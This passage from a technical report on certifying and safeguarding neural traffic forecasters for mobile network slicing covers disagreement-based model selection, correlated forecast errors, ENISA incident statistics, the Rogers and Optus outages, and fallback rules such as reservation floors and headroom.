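Three simple forecasters show why this procedure can find faults that ordinary tests miss. All three learned from loads between 0 and 1, and Ψ contains steady loads x from 0 to 1.4. Model A is the small forecaster, which reserves 0.2 + x at a steady load. Model B is the retrained version from the previous section and reserves 0.19 + x. Model C reserves 0.2 + x up to a load of 1 and 1.2 at higher loads. On loads between 0 and 1, no two models differ by more than 0.01. At a load of 1.4, A reserves 1.60, B reserves 1.59 and C reserves 1.20. The average disagreements are 0.205 for A, 0.200 for B and 0.395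 for C, so the procedure removes C.

One of the paper's tests uses Aurora, a learned program that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. Aurora trained only on artificial data but has to work on the real internet. Amir and colleagues report that disagreement scores ranked models well by their performance on unfamiliar inputs, both for Aurora and for the study's three other tasks (two control problems and simple arithmetic). They also report that their method worked better than gradient searches for disagreement and methods that estimate a model's uncertainty.

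The hypothesis fails when most of the models share a fault. If two of the three forecasters gave flat predictions above a load of 1, the procedure would remove the third, which follows the traffic. Random starting weights can produce different mistakes, but they can't correct a gap in the training data or a limit built into the shared design. Amir and colleagues call their method a heuristic. It proves bounds on how much the models disagree, but it doesn't prove that models that agree will perform well.

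The readings also do not determine demand, so several excellent forecasters could all predict 0.80 just before demand reaches 0.85.

The amount of computation looks manageable for small models. Eight forecasters form 28 pairs, and finding each pair's disagreement to within 0.01 of the peak takes seven queries, so one cell needs 196 queries. At one second per query, one cell takes about three minutes and 470 cells take about 26 hours. Real queries may take much longer, because each involves a network about twice as large as a single forecaster and an input set much wider than a box around one window.

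### Errors that many cells share

If an operator uses the same model in every cell, the model's errors are likely to occur in many cells together. This matters when the cells draw on a shared reserve. Suppose 100 cells each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 0.05 of a cell's peak. If every pair of cells has an error correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

0.05 × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ).

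A reserve of two standard deviations must then be 1.0 cell peak if the errors are independent, 3.3 if their correlation is only 0.1, and 10 if all cells err in the same way. An operator who assumed independence would have less than a third of the reserve needed at a correlation of 0.1.

Certificates avoid this problem for altered readings. If an attack can lower each forecast by at most 0.1 of its cell's peak, it can lower 100 forecasts by at most 10 cell peaks in total, even if the attacks all coincide. A certificate sets no such limit when an unusual holiday causes every cell's model to underestimate traffic.

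The operator could use different kinds of model in neighbouring cells, but would have to train and verify all of them. This would reduce errors caused by a single design, but not errors caused by an event missing from all the training data. Separate models for each cell, as in the Milan experiment, still share a design and a training period.

### What has caused large outages

Equipment and configuration failures can interrupt service no matter how good the forecasts are. Telecom operators in the European Union report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) measures the harm in user hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the hours the incident lasted.

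| Root cause | Incidents in 2024 | User hours lost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 |

Faulty software changes and updates, which fall under both system failures and human errors, caused the loss of 524 million user hours, or 30% of the total (the figure in the summary at the front is 515 million). In 2023 they had caused 2,731 million of the 3,906 million user hours lost.

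Malicious actions caused about a tenth of the loss, or 184 million user hours. Arson accounted for 93 million of these, cable cuts for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million. From 2012 to 2024, nearly half of all malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service with traffic. A certificate for a forecaster does not prevent fires or denial-of-service attacks. Malicious incidents were rarer than system failures in 2024, but the average one caused a loss of 12 million user hours, compared with 5 million for a system failure.

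These statistics are weak evidence about attacks on forecasters. They cover only incidents above a reporting threshold, which ten minutes of slow video in one slice would not reach. Thresholds greatly affect the counts. Romania's regulator alone recorded 861 incidents in 2024, according to Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster*, and power supply problems caused more than 55% of them. Forecasters are also mostly research systems, so past outages cannot show what would happen if operators relied on forecasters widely.

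The mix of causes may also be changing. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, notes that malicious actions suddenly overtook malfunctions in ENISA's incident data for 2025, and that the reason is not clear from ENISA's graphs. Those data do not appear to be specific to telecoms. In Portugal, power cuts and natural events still caused most of the 87 telecom incidents in 2025, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026).

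Two official investigations show how large outages develop, though neither attributes the outage to a traffic forecaster. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed services for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the outage to staff who deleted a filter while tidying router settings. Routing information then flooded the central routers, which had no limit on how much they accepted, and they crashed within minutes.

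The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the whole upgrade high risk, but after the earlier phases succeeded, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low". As a result, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers. An operator could make the same mistake with a forecaster by treating five successful retrainings as evidence that the sixth needs no checks.

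Safety limits on routers shut down the network of the Australian operator Optus in November 2023. According to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, a scheduled upgrade at an exchange run by Optus's parent company sent traffic over another link and changed the routing information that reached Optus. About 90 routers exceeded a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves. The outage lasted about twelve hours and affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. According to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, Optus told the Senate that the limits were default settings. Its chief executive said her team had not known about the failsafe.

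By comparison, attacks added 40 shortages a year in the first Milan estimate, which total less than seven hours per cell. Some users may have slow service during those hours, whereas most Rogers and Optus customers had no service during the outages.

Bad weather can also reduce capacity that the operator has already promised. Jacoby and colleagues measured 25 wireless links in New York that use very high radio frequencies. On one link, heavy rain weakened the signal by more than 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000 in power, and caused temporary outages. A link cannot carry 8 Gbit/s of traffic during an outage, even if the demand forecast was certified.

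They propose accepting new slices based on a forecast of the link's capacity, and accepting none while existing slices have less capacity than they need. When capacity falls, the program divides what is left to minimise the total penalty, and each slice's penalty rises more steeply as its share approaches zero. Suppose two slices need 6 Gbit/s each and the link drops to 8 Gbit/s. Serving one slice fully would leave the other with 2 Gbit/s, so under a steep enough penalty the program gives each slice 4 Gbit/s. In simulations based on real measurements, the system earned up to 3.5 times as much revenue as simple admission rules. The system reduces the damage from rain, but it can't guarantee service when capacity drops to zero.

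### Safeguards that work with any model

Some simple rules limit the damage from a bad forecast, whatever its cause. The operator places them between the forecaster and the allocator, so they keep working after retraining, poisoning or a software fault in the model. The examples use the small forecaster. The guarantees assume that the allocator allocates what the rule specifies.

| Safeguard | Rule in the example | Guarantee | Cost |
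|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Reserve at least 0.70 | The reservation never falls below 0.70 | 0.40 of extra idle capacity at night, when the model would reserve 0.30 |
| Headroom | Add 0.10 to every forecast | Covers demand that exceeds the forecast by up to 0.10 | 0.10 more in every interval |
| Limit on decreases | Lower the reservation by at most 0.02 per interval | False low readings take effect slowly | Slow release of capacity when traffic really falls |
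| Fallback forecaster | Reserve the larger of the model's forecast and a simple rule's | The reservation never falls below the simple rule's | Surplus whenever the simple rule is too high |
| Input check | Use the simple rule alone if a reading is outside a stated range | The model never controls capacity on such inputs | Worse forecasts after false alarms |

A floor protects a slice from errors in other slices' forecasts as well as in its own. In the earlier block example, the factory slice lost a block because of a false rise in the video forecast. A floor of two blocks for the factory slice would have prevented this. But if the video slice also had a floor of two, all four of the site's blocks would be reserved, and neither slice could borrow capacity from the other.

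Headroom covers shortfalls up to its size, whether they come from genuine surges or attacks. With 0.05 added to every forecast, the small forecaster would have covered the demand of 0.85. A certificate can help the operator choose the size. If a proof shows that an attack can lower the forecast by at most 0.10, headroom of 0.10 keeps the reservation at least as large as untampered readings would have produced without headroom. For 470 cells with a peak of 10 Gbit/s each, this headroom totals 470 Gbit/s.

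Limiting how fast the reservation can fall gives the operator time to react to an attack. In the earlier feedback example, a sustained attack cut the reservation to 0.55 in the first interval and eventually to 0.20, while demand stayed at 0.6. If the reservation can fall by only 0.02 per interval from 0.80, it still covers demand for the first ten intervals. With five-minute intervals, this gives staff or a detector 50 minutes to notice the attack before the first shortage. The reservation keeps falling after that, so the rule delays the damage but does not limit its final size. When traffic really falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the rule takes 20 intervals, or 100 minutes, to release the surplus.

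Limiting increases stops one slice from suddenly taking capacity from others, but it also slows the response to a real surge in traffic. With a limit of 0.05 per interval, the small forecaster could raise its reservation only from 0.80 to 0.85 after the concert, although its forecast is 0.925. An operator who mainly fears shortages in a slice should therefore limit decreases more strictly than increases.

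A fallback forecaster is most useful when it relies on data that the attacker can't alter. Suppose the fallback rule requires reserving last week's load at the same hour plus 0.1, and that load was 0.65. If an attacker lowers both current readings from 0.6 to 0.5, the neural network reserves 0.70 but the rule requires 0.75. The rule works only if nobody altered last week's records, and it would not have helped in the first week of a lockdown.

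Simple forecasters can be much less accurate. On Facebook traffic, Lo Schiavo and colleagues measured a normalized squared error of 0.140 for D-Linear, a linear model, and 0.007 for Informer, a transformer. N-Beats, a deep neural network, had an error of 0.126, so complexity alone doesn't ensure accuracy. If an operator used D-Linear in 1% of intervals and Informer in the rest, the average error would rise 19%, from 0.007 to about 0.0083. The real increase could be larger, since the system would switch to D-Linear mostly when traffic is unusual and hard to predict. An attacker might also trigger the switch, so the operator has to consider the worst case of both models.

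The Rogers and Optus outages suggest two requirements for a fallback forecaster. Rogers' engineers could not reach their routers remotely because the management network depended on the network that had failed. A fallback that reads the same database as the main model has a similar weakness, so it should read from a separate one. At Optus, some 3G masts stayed on although they could not carry calls, and Optus suggested that this kept some phones from looking for another network to make emergency calls. A main forecaster that crashes and leaves its last output in place could likewise prevent a switch to the fallback, so each forecast should have a timestamp and expire.

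An input check with a fallback can extend a certificate's guarantee to inputs the certificate does not cover. Suppose the operator has proved that the model reserves at least 0.70 whenever both readings lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If the program uses the model only when both readings are in that range, and otherwise uses a fallback that always reserves at least 0.70, then the reservation is at least 0.70 for every input. The check does not detect false readings within the range. If an attacker changes a load of 0.8 to 0.6, the program still uses the model, which then reserves too little for a demand of 0.85.

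A check can also reject a correct reading when capacity is already short. A rule that discards any rise of more than 0.2 would discard the reading of 0.85 after the concert. If the program then repeats the old value of 0.6, it again reserves 0.80 and the shortage continues. It would be safer to run the model with both values and take the larger reservation, 0.925, although this reserves surplus capacity when the high reading is false.

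The operator also needs to test what happens when a safeguard triggers in every cell at once. If one event switches all 470 cells to a fallback that reserves an extra 1 Gbit/s per cell, the network needs another 470 Gbit/s. The rule may still be sensible for each cell on its own, just as a limit at Optus was sensible for a single router.

### When a floor makes a certificate unnecessary

An operator can enforce a fixed minimum without a proof. The minimum must depend only on information an attacker can't change, such as the contract or the time of day, and the site must have enough capacity to meet all its slices' minimums at once. For example, if a contract promises an ambulance service 2 Gbit/s at all times, the operator can reserve that amount permanently. This guarantee is as strong as a certificate's, and it still holds after the forecaster is retrained.

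The operator then has to compare the cost of idle capacity with the cost of verification. Suppose a slice's load is 0.6 for 16 hours a day and 0.1 at night. The small forecaster reserves an average of 0.63 over the day. A constant floor of 0.70 raises this average by 21%, to 0.77. A floor of 0.70 by day and 0.30 at night adds nothing on an ordinary day, because the forecaster already reserves at least that much.

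A fixed floor wastes more capacity when demand is harder to predict from the time of day. If a slice sometimes needs 0.2 and sometimes 0.9 at the same hour, a floor that always covers 0.9 makes the forecast irrelevant. Such a slice needs a floor that follows the load, which requires either extra capacity to cover the largest measurement error or a certificate that the forecaster's margin already covers it. The certificate is justified when the capacity it frees for other slices is worth more than the work of proving it.
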